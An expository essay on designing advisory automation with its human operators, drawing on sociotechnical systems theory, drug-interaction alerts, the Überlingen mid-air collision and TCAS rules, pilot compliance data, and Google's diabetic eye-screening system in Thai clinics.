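# Designing advisory automation together with the people who use it

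## Advisory automation and the people who use it

Advisory automation recommends, warns or criticises but leaves the action to a person. In an airliner's cockpit, the collision warning system tracks nearby aircraft and issues a resolution advisory when one comes too close. This is an instruction to climb, descend or adjust vertical speed, which the pilot carries out. In a hospital, prescribing software interrupts a doctor with an alert when a new drug may react badly with one the patient already takes. A more recent kind of advisory automation uses a large language model, a program trained on very large collections of text to produce new text. The model processes a patient's record and returns comments, for example that the symptoms also fit a second diagnosis or that a test is missing.

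Unlike advisory automation, automation that acts keeps operating until someone intervenes. An autopilot keeps moving the control surfaces and an automated insulin pump keeps changing the dose, whereas a comment on a patient record has no effect if nobody heeds it. Human-factors researchers draw finer distinctions, by stages and levels of automation, and this simple one blurs in some cases, such as a draft prescription that a doctor signs with one click, which is advice mostly in name.

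The operator is the person who does the work and receives the advice, such as a pilot, an air traffic controller, a nurse or a doctor. AI companies also use this word for businesses that build products on their models, so a hospital that licenses a model could be the operator and the doctor a user. The older sense, from cockpits and control rooms, is the one that matters for advisory automation because it refers to the person who has to decide.

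The person who uses advisory automation usually holds authority, the recognised right to make the final decision, including when sources of advice conflict. Whether the decision is good depends on context, meaning the facts about the situation, place and work that determine whether a piece of advice is right and usable. For example, an alert about a drug that the patient stopped taking last year applies a sound rule to outdated facts. When a hospital buys an advisory system, the results for its patients depend on joint performance, which is how well the operator and the system do the task together, as opposed to either alone.

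### Coal mines and joint optimisation

The idea that people and equipment produce a result together, and should be designed together, comes from English coal mining. According to *The evolution of socio-technical systems* (Trist, 1981), productivity in Britain's newly nationalised mines was not keeping pace with mechanisation in 1949, absenteeism averaged 20 percent, and men were leaving for the factories. Eric Trist worked at the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations in London, where Ken Bamforth, a former miner, was training as an industrial researcher.

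*A Review of Sociotechnical Systems Theory* (Walker, Stanton and colleagues, 2008) describes how Trist and Bamforth interviewed twenty miners at length, along with managers and trainers, for their 1951 paper. Before mechanisation, small groups had run the whole cycle of getting coal and supervised themselves, which Trist and Bamforth called "responsible autonomy". The mechanised "longwall" method enlarged the scale of the work and split it into jobs in which each man did one task. The machinery worked as its engineers intended, but the groups that had coordinated the work disappeared, and supervisors took over the coordination.

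At Bamforth's old colliery in South Yorkshire, miners on a new seam had revived self-managing groups while using modern equipment, with few accidents, little absence and high output. The experiment excited the paper's authors, but the regional coal board feared losing managerial control and objected to any mention of it. The 1951 paper therefore covers only conventional longwall working and the harm it did, and evidence for a remedy came later.

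Some of that evidence comes from *Alternative Work Organizations*, in which Trist, Higgin and colleagues compared two coal faces in the same seam at neighbouring pits. Both faces used the same cutting technology and had identical task roles. On the conventional face, the men worked in 14 separate groups, each with its own task and pay. On the other, 41 men formed a single group, split their earnings equally and rotated tasks and shifts as they saw fit. After an allowance for poorer haulage, the conventional face reached 78 percent of its estimated potential output and the single group reached 95 percent. Absence was 20 percent on the conventional face and 8.2 percent in the single group. The conventional face was behind schedule at the end of 69 percent of filling shifts, compared with 5 percent for the single group.

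On the conventional coal face, the cutting men were paid by the yard and did not mind leaving coal for others to dig out. The fillers were paid by the ton and set roof supports with little thought for the shift that had to move them. About a quarter of all working time at the face went on work that one group had made for another. A prescribing alert can also make work for another group, since each doctor spends seconds dismissing it while the committee that added it to the software spends none.

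The study compared one pair of coal faces, and Trist and colleagues claim to have established the direction of the effect but not its size. They expected the best conventional faces to outproduce the weaker self-managing ones. Pay changed along with the organisation of work, so the comparison cannot show which had the larger effect. A coal-cutting machine also gives no advice. A worker more like today's operator appears in the Tavistock studies of chemical plants and power stations later in the 1950s, where Trist describes a worker who now stood "outside the technology, adjusting, interpreting, monitoring", and who needed conceptual and perceptual skills more than manual ones.

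The term socio-technical system came from this work. It refers to the technology, people, procedures and organisation that together produce an outcome. The design aim is joint optimisation, which means designing the social and technical parts together and judging them by their combined results. Mumford, in *Socio-Technical Design*, adds that the two should carry equal weight whenever possible. The practical reason, according to Walker and colleagues, is that improving one part alone, usually the technical one, tends to multiply interactions that nobody designed, some of them harmful. For example, an alert system that catches every conceivable drug interaction detects well but works poorly on the ward, because it produces more alerts than a doctor can read.

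The word "optimisation" suggests more precision than the idea has, because there is no common scale for weighing a point of accuracy against a minute of a doctor's attention. Many companies tried the approach in the 1970s, but by Mumford's account few of the attempts lasted, because managers found bureaucracy safer.

### Principles that bear on advice

In 1976 Albert Cherns, an associate of the Tavistock Institute, summarized the institute's experience in nine principles. Mumford explains each of them, and most apply readily to advisory automation. Cherns wanted designers to specify only what is essential. For a cockpit warning, that is a lot, because the pilot has seconds and must know beforehand which instruction prevails. For a language model commenting on a patient's record, designers may need to specify who must see the comment and by when, but probably not the order in which a clinician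 goes through the notes. Cherns also held that people should control deviations as near as possible to where they arise. That favours an alert at the moment of prescribing over a report to the pharmacy a week later.

On the same view, information should go first to the people who need it to act. In Mumford's example, efficiency data should reach the work group before it reaches management. Figures on how often doctors override alerts are the same kind of data, and a hospital that sends them only to management has built a surveillance tool. Under Cherns's principle of support congruence, an organisation should reward the behaviour it says it wants, so a hospital that asks doctors to question the software should not treat every override as misconduct. People also need more skills than an ordinary day requires. Operators, for example, need to be able to do the task unaided when the adviser is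 wrong or out of service. Operators who are to make the final decisions at work should also have a say in the design, which is never finished.

Chris Clegg revised the principles in 2000 with information technology in mind. *Advancing socio-technical systems thinking* (Davis, Challenger and colleagues, 2014) treats Clegg's phrase "design is systemic" as the core of the approach: a change to one part of an organisation will disappoint if nobody considers what it requires of the other parts. *Designing Socio-Technical Systems* (McKay, Davis and colleagues, 2020) sets out seven of Clegg's principles, including that design involves choices, that it should serve the business, its users and their managers, and that it is contingent, with no single best solution. For example, an alert that suits a teaching hospital with a pharmacist on every ward may be useless in a clinic with one nurse.

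The principle about choices is easy to agree with but also easy to break. McKay and colleagues warn that designers often decide who does what early and without noticing, based on their own assumptions. One common habit is to automate everything feasible and leave the rest to people, which with advisory automation means checking the machine.

The principles are drawn from experience and are not a tested theory. They can conflict, as when each work group should have freedom but responses must be uniform. They also predate AI systems that generate their own wording. Herrmann (2024) addressed that gap in *Comparing Socio-technical Design Principles with Guidelines for Human-centered AI*. Human-centred AI is a movement to design AI around people's interests and control, and its guidelines include transparency, fairness, autonomy, privacy and safety. Herrmann drew 44 such aspects from 18 papers,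 in a search that ended in 2024, and compared them with eight socio-technical rules of thumb. Herrmann and colleagues had earlier checked those rules against 306 problems from 13 cases in settings such as health care and manufacturing.

Herrmann finds gaps in both the AI guidelines and the socio-technical tradition. The guidelines focus mainly on technical features and neglect the organisational and social practices that could make up for an AI system's shortcomings. For example, a clinician who cannot follow a model's comment needs more transparency, which could come from a better explanation on the screen or from an expert colleague. Someone may also trust a system because a colleague they trust does. The socio-technical tradition has concentrated on people inside the work system and neglected fairness towards those outside it. It has also neglected how trying a system out, and being able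 to intervene in it, builds trust.

The comparison is conceptual. Only one of the 13 earlier cases involved AI, and Herrmann did not test whether following the revised rules improves decisions. A designer can use the comparison as a list of likely omissions.

### Why an adviser changes the work

Advisory software can add new tasks to people's work even as it takes over old ones. Software that checks for drug interactions spares the doctor from recalling them, but the doctor now has to read the alert, work out whether its facts hold for this patient, weigh it against the reasons for the prescription and, in many systems, record a reason if they override it. Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, makes the general point that transferring tasks to AI can create new sub-tasks that widen what people have to contribute.

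People also gradually stop doing old tasks. A doctor who expects an alert may stop looking up interactions. The pharmacist who fills the prescription may assume that the doctor has dealt with any warning, and a manager may shorten appointments because the software is supposed to save time. Davis and colleagues describe a work system as six connected parts: people, goals and measures, technology, buildings and infrastructure, culture, and working practices. The software is technology, but the pharmacist's assumption is a working practice and the shorter appointments follow from a goal, so testing the software alone will reveal neither.

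According to Herrmann, management regulations take effect only to the extent that they become part of everyday practice, which rests largely on conventions that grow out of informal talk. A rule can require clinicians to consider every comment from the model, but what they do with the fortieth comment of the day depends on a convention, which forms whether or not anyone has designed it.

An organisation can respond by using only systems of proven reliability, or it can accept a less reliable system and have people oversee it closely. Close oversight keeps people's knowledge in use, but it takes effort. Its success depends on how well people's trust matches the system's quality, because they may ignore good advice if they trust the system too little or accept bad advice if they trust it too much.

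### Four outcomes of one alert

In a hypothetical case, a doctor is about to prescribe the antibiotic clarithromycin to a patient whose record lists simvastatin, a cholesterol drug. An alert advises against the combination because it can cause serious muscle damage. The rule behind the alert is correct, but the advice is right only if the patient still takes simvastatin.

| | The doctor accepts the advice | The doctor rejects the advice |
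|---|---|---|
| **Advice right:** the patient still takes simvastatin | The doctor chooses another antibiotic, and the patient avoids the risk. | Disuse: the patient takes both drugs and risks muscle damage. |
| **Advice wrong:** the patient stopped simvastatin months ago | Automation bias: the patient gets a second-choice antibiotic for no reason. | The doctor asks, learns that the record is out of date and prescribes as planned. |

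Disuse means ignoring or rejecting correct advice. It can result from an honest misjudgement or from alert fatigue, the decline in attention caused by too many alerts, especially false ones. Automation bias means accepting wrong advice, or missing a problem because the system did not flag it. As an example of a missed problem, suppose instead that the patient gets simvastatin from another clinic and the record does not list it. No alert appears, the doctor takes that as an all-clear, and the patient ends up on both drugs.

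Two further terms are neutral descriptions of what the doctor did. Compliance is acting as the system advises when it gives an alert, and reliance is taking the absence of an alert as a sign that nothing is wrong. Either can be sensible or mistaken, and a doctor may show much of one and little of the other.

A little arithmetic shows why the accuracy of the device does not fix the result. Let *p* be the share of alerts that are correct, which statisticians call the positive predictive value. It depends partly on the base rate, the share of all cases in which the problem is really present. Let doctors accept a share *h* of the right alerts and a share *f* of the wrong ones. If accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice both lead to good decisions, and the other two outcomes to bad ones, then

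share of good decisions = *p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *f*).

If 90 of 100 alerts are right, a doctor who accepts all 100 makes 90 good decisions. One who accepts 60 of the right alerts and rejects 8 of the 10 wrong ones makes 68. One who accepts 85 of the right alerts and rejects 6 of the wrong ones makes 91. Overriding alerts improves on blind acceptance only when the operator rejects more wrong alerts than right ones, and at this level of accuracy there are only 10 wrong ones to reject. If only 30 of the 100 alerts were right, a doctor who dismissed every one would make 70 good decisions, and heavy overriding would look much less like negligence. This count treats all errors as equal, although muscle damage is worse than a second-choice antibiotic. It also leaves out cases in which the system issued no alert.

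The designer's tasks follow from this, roughly in order. The designer decides what belongs to the system, finds out what context the advice needs, and settles what the operator does and who makes the final decision. The designer then sets the threshold for alerts, chooses a way of presenting advice that lets people judge it, and fits the system into the working day. Often the system first runs in shadow mode, recording its advice on live cases without showing it to anyone. Finally, the designer tests people and system together, and keeps testing after launch.

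## Deciding what belongs to the system: the Überlingen collision

The designer's first task is to decide whose actions and information count as part of the system. The mid-air collision near Überlingen, on Lake Constance in southern Germany, shows the danger of counting only the equipment. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev Tu-154M carrying 60 passengers and nine crew from Moscow to Barcelona collided with a DHL Boeing 757 cargo plane flying from Bergamo to Brussels with two pilots aboard. All 71 people died. Both aircraft carried collision avoidance devices that worked as designed.

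The main account is *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by BFU, the German federal bureau that investigates air accidents. BFU found two immediate causes: the air traffic controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew descended although their device advised a climb. The underlying causes were poor staffing at the control centre and contradictory rules about the device.

### How the device times its warnings

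The device is the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS. Kuchar and Drumm (2007), in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*, describe how it works. Once a second it sends a radio query to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply automatically with their altitude. The delay before each reply gives the distance to the other aircraft, and the change between replies gives the closing speed. Dividing the distance by the closing speed gives the time left until the aircraft meet:

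τ = *R* / (−d*R*/d*t*)

Here *R* is the distance and d*R*/d*t* is its rate of change, which is negative while the aircraft approach each other. The typical thresholds above 20,000 feet are 48 seconds for a traffic advisory, which prompts the crew to look for the other aircraft, and 35 seconds for a resolution advisory (Ladkin, 2004, *Causal Analysis of the ACAS/TCAS Sociotechnical System*).

At a closing speed of 700 knots, or nautical miles per hour, the 35-second threshold is 700 × 35 ÷ 3,600 = 6.8 nautical miles. At 350 knots it is half that distance, so the crews have the same time to react. Engineers have since refined the formula, but the original version comes close to what happened at Überlingen, where the resolution advisories came 36 seconds before the collision, with the aircraft about 7 nautical miles apart.

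The device then projects the results of a climb and a descent, assuming that the pilot begins to respond after 5 seconds and accelerates at a quarter of gravity to a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute. It selects the direction that gives more separation, and the two aircraft's devices coordinate over a data link so that one crew climbs while the other descends. At Überlingen the Boeing was 25 to 50 feet lower than the Tupolev, so its crew received the advisory to descend.

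The calculation does not include what a controller has told either crew. The device also cannot detect bad weather or aircraft without transponders, and Kuchar and Drumm give such limitations as a major reason why it only advises.

### The last two and a half minutes

Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic control company, was responsible for both aircraft. One controller in Zurich was handling all the traffic because his colleague had gone to rest, a practice that management had tolerated for years. Technicians were working on the radar system, which left it without a visual alert that would have warned him roughly two and a half minutes before the collision. He did not know the alert was missing. The main telephone system was off for most of this time and the backup was faulty. He was also guiding a late Airbus towards Friedrichshafen from a second workstation and on a second radio frequency.

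The times below come from BFU and are in Coordinated Universal Time.

| Time | Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 21:33:03 | 149 | The Tupolev's crew begins to discuss an aircraft on the TCAS display, at the same altitude. |
| 21:33:24 | 128 | An alarm alerts a controller in Karlsruhe, who tries to phone Zurich and cannot get through. |
| 21:33:49 | 103 | The Zurich controller's last chance to keep the required separation with a normal descent passes. |
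| 21:34:42 | 50 | Both crews receive a traffic advisory. The Boeing's copilot is away from his seat. |
| 21:34:49 | 43 | The controller begins an instruction to the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet because of crossing traffic. |
| 21:34:56 | 36 | The Tupolev's pilot pushes the control column forward. At the same moment the resolution advisories arrive: climb for the Tupolev, descend for the Boeing. |
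| 21:34:58 | 34 | The Boeing's commander switches off the autopilot and starts to descend. |
| 21:34:59 | 33 | The Tupolev's copilot points out the advisory to climb. The instructor, who is in command, answers that the controller is guiding them down. |
| 21:35:03 | 29 | The controller repeats his instruction, and the instructor acknowledges it. |
| 21:35:10 | 22 | The Boeing's crew receives an advisory to descend faster. |
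| 21:35:12 | 20 | The controller tells the Tupolev's crew of traffic at two o'clock, ahead to the right. The Boeing is at ten o'clock, ahead to the left. |
| 21:35:19 | 13 | The Boeing's crew reports a "TCAS descent". The controller is dealing with the Airbus and does not hear it. |
| 21:35:24 | 8 | The Tupolev's crew receives an advisory to climb faster, and the copilot points it out. |
| 21:35:32 | 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet. |

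The copilot who questioned the descent had no assigned role on that flight and sat behind the two pilots at the controls. The BFU could not establish why the instructor overruled him. The instructor may have trusted controllers more than the device, or may not have known that the other crew would normally receive the opposite advisory. He had attended a course on the device but had never practised with it in a simulator. The Boeing's pilots had practised in one, but their scenarios never included an advisory that contradicted a controller.

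### What each person knew

Ladkin, a computer scientist at the University of Bielefeld, compared what the controller and the two crews knew in the first seconds after the advisories. He counted as known everything a person had received or could correctly infer, and ignored the limits of human memory and attention.

| | Controller | Boeing's crew | Tupolev's crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing's position | Known | Known | Known horizontally, but not its altitude |
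| Tupolev's position | Known | Known horizontally, but not its altitude | Known |
| Existence of resolution advisories | Unknown | Known | Known |
| Third aircraft at the Tupolev's two o'clock | No such belief | No such belief | Believed, wrongly |

On this analysis, the three parties understood the situation in contradictory ways, and paying closer attention would not have reconciled them. The controller could not learn of the advisories until a pilot reported one by radio, and the Boeing's crew did so 23 seconds after the advisory. Meanwhile, he repeated an instruction that contradicted the advisory.

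Some entries in the table need correcting. The cockpit display gives the relative altitude of other aircraft, and 54 seconds before the collision the Tupolev's commander under supervision, who was flying, had read it out as zero. The controller's information was less accurate than the table suggests. His radar picture updated only every 12 seconds, so he said the Boeing was at 36,000 feet when it had already descended to about 35,600.

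The entry on the third aircraft is the least certain. Ladkin holds that the controller's slip led the instructor to believe there was a second conflict, with an aircraft not shown on his display. BFU's human-factors analysis describes confusion and a search in the wrong part of the sky. When the instructor asked where the traffic was, the copilot said it was on the left. The slip came 16 seconds after the resolution advisories, when the Tupolev was already descending, so it cannot have started the descent, though it may help explain why the crew continued it.

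BFU's appendices, *Reconstruction of flightpath of B757-200 and TU154M according to radardata*, include dissenting statements by three governments. Russia argued that the Tupolev's crew could not have followed the advisory, because they were already at 35,500 feet and the controller had reported traffic above them. It added that the Boeing's crew were on the same frequency, heard the instructions to the Tupolev and could have avoided the collision. In BFU's view, of the Boeing's crew only the commander could hear the first instruction, and his own advisory sounded during the last second of that instruction. He probably never worked out what the instruction meant for him. A designer who lists what people know should therefore distinguish what they hear from what they have time to understand.

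### Contradictory rules on obeying

The Tupolev's instructor had seconds to choose between two instructions, and the documents that should have established which one to follow contradicted each other. Ladkin and the BFU collected these documents, several of which came from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards.

| Document | Position on resolution advisories |
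|---|---|
| Training material from Eurocontrol, the European air navigation organisation | Always follow them. |
| Leaflet from the Joint Aviation Authorities, a group of European regulators | Follow the advisory if it conflicts with a controller's instruction. |
| ICAO Annex 10, on technical standards | Avoid manoeuvres in the opposite direction. |
| ICAO Annex 2, on the rules of the air | The commander remains responsible for whatever action will best avert a collision. |
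| ICAO operating procedures | Advisories assist pilots, who keep their best judgement and full authority. |
| German aeronautical handbook | Follow them, unless the commander can see the other aircraft and decides that no change of path is necessary. |
| Device manufacturer's guide | The device is a backup to air traffic control, but pilots must follow advisories unless they invoke emergency authority. |
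| Tupolev operations manual | Looking out and obeying controllers are the main ways to avoid a collision, and the device is an additional one. |

These documents did not all have the same force. Eurocontrol's material was only a recommendation, and the leaflet had no legal effect because neither aircraft came from a member state. The Tupolev manual also contradicted itself, since another passage prohibited manoeuvring against an advisory. Ladkin argues that descending was the only decision consistent with all the required procedures, once their exceptions are included. That prohibition makes his conclusion hard to accept, but he is right that the crew had no single, clear rule.

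The BFU traced part of the confusion to the word "backup". A pilot can take it to mean that the device matters only when air traffic control is absent. The designers intended the device as a last line of defence, for use after air traffic control has failed to keep aircraft apart.

### Was the avoidance system a cause?

After the accident many people commented that TCAS had performed perfectly. Ladkin replies that equipment cannot avoid a collision unless a crew manoeuvres. He therefore uses the name Airborne Collision Avoidance System, or ACAS, for the equipment, crews and procedures together, and argues that its use was a necessary cause of the accident. He relies on a counterfactual test, under which one event is a necessary cause of another if the second would not have happened without the first. His argument runs as follows:

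1. The Boeing's commander descended because he followed the procedure for a resolution advisory.
2. Without the advisory he would not have descended, since he had clearance to fly level at 36,000 feet.
3. If the Boeing had not descended, the aircraft would not have collided, because the Tupolev would have passed beneath it.
4. The advisory and the commander's response both belong to the avoidance system, so the descent was the system's own behaviour.
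5. By the counterfactual test, the descent was a necessary cause of the collision.
6. Therefore the use of the avoidance system was a necessary cause of the collision.

The argument depends most on the third premise, and the evidence for it is strong. Ladkin estimates that the Tupolev would have passed about 600 feet below the Boeing. The recorded collision altitude implies a gap of about 1,100 feet, which strengthens his case. The BFU also concluded that the controller's late instruction would have averted the collision if the devices had not reacted.

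The conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because a necessary cause need not be a defect. The controller's instruction, the Tupolev crew's decision and even the two departure times were also necessary causes. In its dissenting statement, Switzerland cited a simulation in which the initial advisories would have separated the aircraft safely if both crews had followed them accurately. The BFU assumes that the Tupolev's crew would have followed the advisory if the controller had not already told them to descend.

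Either source of advice would therefore probably have prevented the collision on its own. But both aircraft descended, because one crew followed the controller and the other followed the device. An engineer testing only the device, or a manager reviewing only the controller's instruction, could have found that it would have worked.

Timing also mattered. *Work Practice Simulation of Complex Human-Automation Systems in Safety Critical Situations* (Clancey, Linde and colleagues, 2013) reports a simulation for NASA of the people and equipment involved and charts ten runs of the scenario. In one run, the Tupolev was already descending when its device calculated the advisories, so the Boeing's crew received the advisory to climb. In another, similar to the real event, the aircraft crossed with less than 50 feet between them. In a third, the Tupolev's crew ignored the advisory, the controller intervened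 later, and the aircraft crossed more than 600 feet apart.

### A wrong assumption about the pilot

The part of the software that can reverse an advisory did have a defect. If the situation keeps getting worse, the device can change "climb" to "descend" on one aircraft and do the opposite on the other. At Überlingen, a reversal would have matched what the Tupolev was already doing, and the Boeing's crew, who had obeyed every advisory so far, would presumably have climbed.

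Kuchar and Drumm explain why neither device reversed its advice. Only the device with priority could start a reversal, and the Tupolev's had priority because its transponder address was lower. The Tupolev was descending, but its device based its predictions on the climb it had advised, so they showed enough separation until the last few seconds. Giving the Boeing priority would probably not have helped, because a reversal also required a vertical gap of at least 100 feet and the two aircraft stayed closer than that throughout.

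The engineers set these conditions because a reversal at the wrong moment can cause a collision, and the BFU adds that frequent reversals would undermine pilots' trust. But two aircraft approaching each other at 700 knots while descending together were still in danger. Ladkin concludes that the requirements themselves were faulty because they did not match their purpose.

European researchers found ten events, including Überlingen, in which one aircraft flew against its advisory, the system did not reverse the advisories, and a collision or near miss followed. Eurocontrol estimated that such situations arose more than 50 times a year in Europe and might cause a collision there every four years.

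Researchers funded by Eurocontrol proposed two changes. The device would check whether its own aircraft was moving as advised, and it would drop the 100-foot condition when two aircraft were chasing each other vertically. Either aircraft's device would then have triggered a reversal at Überlingen. Clancey and colleagues list the revised logic as part of version 7.1 of the device. The revision replaced the assumption that the pilot obeys with a check on what the aircraft is doing, and it left the sensors and the radio link unchanged.

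### Should pilots have to obey?

Three months after the collision, BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow resolution advisories whatever a controller has said, unless doing so is too dangerous. It reasoned that a pilot has no better basis for a decision in the seconds available, when there may not be time to check with the controller. The advisories given to the two crews are also coordinated, and each depends on the other being followed, so the device makes sense only if crews everywhere comply.

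Ladkin called such a mandate "at best premature and at worst potentially dangerous". One objection is that aviation had always left the final decision about an aircraft's safety to its commander. Another is that, although researchers had proved the avoidance algorithms correct for two aircraft, they had also found arrangements of several aircraft that the algorithms cannot resolve. Ladkin describes a three-aircraft case whose outcome nobody had established. He also imagines a pilot who could have good reason to disobey the device's advice to climb, because a controller has warned of an aircraft above that neither the pilot nor the device can detect.

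His objections identify real limits, but they do not show that pilots would do better by using their own judgement. A pilot at night can hardly judge another aircraft's height or distance by eye, and has even less chance of solving a three-aircraft problem in 35 seconds. BFU's exception for danger also leaves some room for a case like the one Ladkin imagines. But the mandate makes everyone depend on the algorithms, which strengthens his demand that engineers establish where the algorithms fail.

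BFU's position prevailed. *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories* (2022), by EUROCONTROL and the airlines' trade association IATA, sets out the duties that follow from ICAO's provisions. Pilots must follow an advisory even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and must never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the advisory. Warnings of a stall, wind shear or nearby terrain take precedence over it. Under the guidance, pilots should also not assume that the aircraft they can see is the one that triggered the advisory, which removes much of the basis for the old German exception. *Resolution advisories* (2025), by the Swiss aviation office BAZL, confirms the duty to obey.

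### Telling the controller, and flying the advisory automatically

Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must stop trying to change that aircraft's path and is not responsible for its separation until the pilot reports that the conflict is over. This rule leaves the gap that Ladkin identified, because the controller's duties change only when the pilot's first report gets through, and at Überlingen it never did.

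BFU therefore recommended in 2004 that ICAO develop an automatic notice to controllers. Kuchar and Drumm describe how suitable ground radars already collected advisories from transponders on each sweep. Researchers have used these messages too, and they confirmed every advisory in the data for a set of Eurocontrol slides, *TCAS pilot compliance assessment* (2020). However, a message that reaches the ground does not necessarily appear on a controller's screen, and the 2022 guidance still relies on pilots to notify controllers at once. A notice would also arrive with some delay, because a radar reads the message only as its beam passes.

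On some Airbus aircraft the autopilot can fly the advisory itself, which removes the delay while a pilot disconnects the autopilot and reacts. But this turns advice into automatic action, and the pilots' role becomes to monitor the manoeuvre and take over if the aircraft does not hold the required vertical speed. A newer avoidance system, ACAS Xa, uses the same displays and range of advisories as TCAS. It selects advisories from a table that engineers optimised in advance against a statistical model of air traffic, so some come at different times than pilots expect.

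### How often pilots comply

Measurements taken after the accident show that pilots often don't respond to advisories as the device's designers assumed. Kuchar and Drumm report on radar monitoring around Boston from June 2005 to January 2006, which recorded 1,725 resolution advisories, about one for every 116 flight hours. When the advisory was to climb, 13 percent of pilots responded as quickly and strongly as the designers assumed. Another 63 percent moved in the right direction but too slowly or too weakly, and 24 percent moved in the opposite direction. Some of the last group probably saw the other aircraft and judged the manoeuvre unnecessary.

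A larger Eurocontrol study covered a year of traffic over the core of Europe. Drozdowski and Michalski's *What's Going On Up There?* summarises its results from nine million flight hours. Pilots followed only 38 percent of advisories, and in 58 percent of cases they did not follow the advisory or flew in the opposite direction. The *IFATCA IFALPA joint statement on TCAS*, from the international federations of controllers and pilots, put opposite responses alone at 34 percent and called the trend alarming.

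The 38 percent figure partly reflects how the researchers scored responses. They used 1,176 advisories that lasted at least 8 seconds and compared the aircraft's vertical speed with the required one. A pilot in level flight whose response exactly matches the device's model reaches 1,500 feet per minute after about 8 seconds. A pilot who must turn a descent of 1,500 feet per minute into an equal climb needs about 11 seconds, and so fails a strict test at 8 seconds despite responding correctly. Drozdowski and Michalski found that compliance improved markedly by 12 seconds, although pilots still flew almost a third of advisories incorrectly.

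In 2021 the researchers added a second scoring method, which gives credit for a manoeuvre that is under way and has a separate category for weak responses. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022), which contains the full study, still concludes that pilots often fly advisories incorrectly. IATA planned to add the second method to its data dashboard for airlines in 2025.

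Pilots' own reports are more favourable. EUROCONTROL and IATA's *TCAS RA Not Followed* surveyed 3,800 pilots from 95 countries, who reported not following 15 percent of advisories and responding in the opposite direction to 6 percent. The most common reason for not following, at 45 percent, was that they could see the other aircraft. The radar study did not examine reasons, according to a summary titled *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*. It found about 50 aircraft a day flying with resolution advisories switched off for longer than the rules allow.

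None of these figures is a failure rate for the device. IATA and EUROCONTROL estimate that TCAS reduces the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about five, and many incorrect responses do no harm because the aircraft would have missed each other anyway. But in the same guidance they call the pilot's response the most important single factor in the device's performance. Requiring pilots to obey the device has not been enough to make them respond as the engineers assumed.

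### A procedure for drawing the boundary

Ladkin considers it less urgent to decide whether the controller formally belongs to the avoidance system than to analyse every input that can change its behaviour. His analysis suggests a procedure that a designer can use for any advisory system:

1. List every person and device whose input can change the outcome. For each one, ask whether the result could be different if they acted differently, stayed silent or gave false information.
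2. Write down what each of them knows and when they learn it, including delays in displays, radio calls and telephone lines.
3. Write down what each may do, according to the documents they actually use.
4. Compare the instructions that could reach the same person at the same time. For each conflict, decide which instruction prevails and check that everyone involved knows it.

Applied to Überlingen, the procedure gives the following table.

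| Person or device | Knowledge and its timing | Possible action | Possible conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zurich controller | Radar picture every 12 seconds; advisories only by radio report | Instruct either crew | With either crew's advisory |
| Karlsruhe controller | Alarm 128 seconds before the collision | Phone Zurich; the rules did not allow a direct warning to the aircraft | None, but also no working telephone line |
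| Tupolev's instructor | Both instructions within seconds of each other | Decide whom to obey | Between the controller and the device |
| Tupolev's copilot | The same as the instructor | Speak up, without an assigned role | With the instructor |
| Boeing's crew | Their own advisory; the commander also heard the controller | Follow the advisory and report it | With the other crew's manoeuvre |
| The two TCAS devices | Each other's altitude and chosen direction, but not the controller's instruction | Advise, strengthen or reverse | With the controller |

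The counterfactual test in the first step has no natural limit, since it would also include the person who scheduled the flights. A practical limit is to include everyone who can act or send information between the first sign of trouble and the outcome. A second list covers the people who set the conditions, such as the managers who accepted one controller at night and the technicians who switched off the telephones. Bahrain, where the Boeing was registered, objected in its dissenting statement that the BFU had paid too little attention to this group in its conclusions. Without the second list, a designer could settle every conflict in the table and still leave one person to do three jobs.

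In the fourth step, the designer should also work out what happens if the recipient of each instruction ignores it or does the opposite. This check would have exposed the flaw in the reversal logic.

In a hospital, the system identified by this procedure would include much more than the prescribing software that shows a drug alert. For a patient who may be taking simvastatin, it would also include the doctor, the pharmacist, the other clinic that prescribes the drug, and the patient, who may be the only one who knows they stopped taking it. A pharmacist might recommend the antibiotic that the alert advises against, so the hospital has to decide in advance how the doctor should resolve that conflict and whether the pharmacist can see that an alert has appeared.

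## Finding out what context the advice needs

Once designers know who and what belongs to the system, they need to find out which facts determine whether its advice is right and usable. Databases and sensors can supply some of these facts, but only people on site know the rest. Designers who start with the data they already have tend to overlook what those people know, as happened when Google took an eye-screening system to Thailand.

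### An eye-screening system in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensing layer at the back of the eye, and untreated damage can cause blindness. Google developed a deep-learning system, a program that learns from many example images, to find this damage in photographs. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes what happened when Thai clinics used it. The researchers observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics, in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai according to Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*.

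Before the system arrived, a nurse photographed the patient's eyes and made a first assessment, and an ophthalmologist, usually somewhere else, decided whether the patient needed an examination. Nurses emailed normal-looking photographs in batches covering several weeks and typically waited another one to two weeks for the results. Some nurses sent abnormal-looking photographs by instant message, but the answer still usually took days. Most nurses felt able to recognise disease but could not grade its severity, and they hoped to learn from the system. They also hoped to use its results as proof for doctors who dismissed their readings; one nurse told Beede and colleagues, "They don't believe us."

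*Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, a 2020 article in MIT Technology Review, describes the difficulties nurses had using the system in clinics. Engineers had trained the model on high-quality scans and set it to reject any photograph below a certain quality. The nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the photographs. Those patients had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for anyone without a car or an understanding employer. Nurses who saw no sign of disease in a rejected photograph thought the trip unnecessary, and they sometimes lost time retaking or editing pictures. The system also sent each photograph over the internet for processing. A nurse at a clinic with a slow connection reported screening only ten patients in two hours, although people had been waiting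 since six in the morning.

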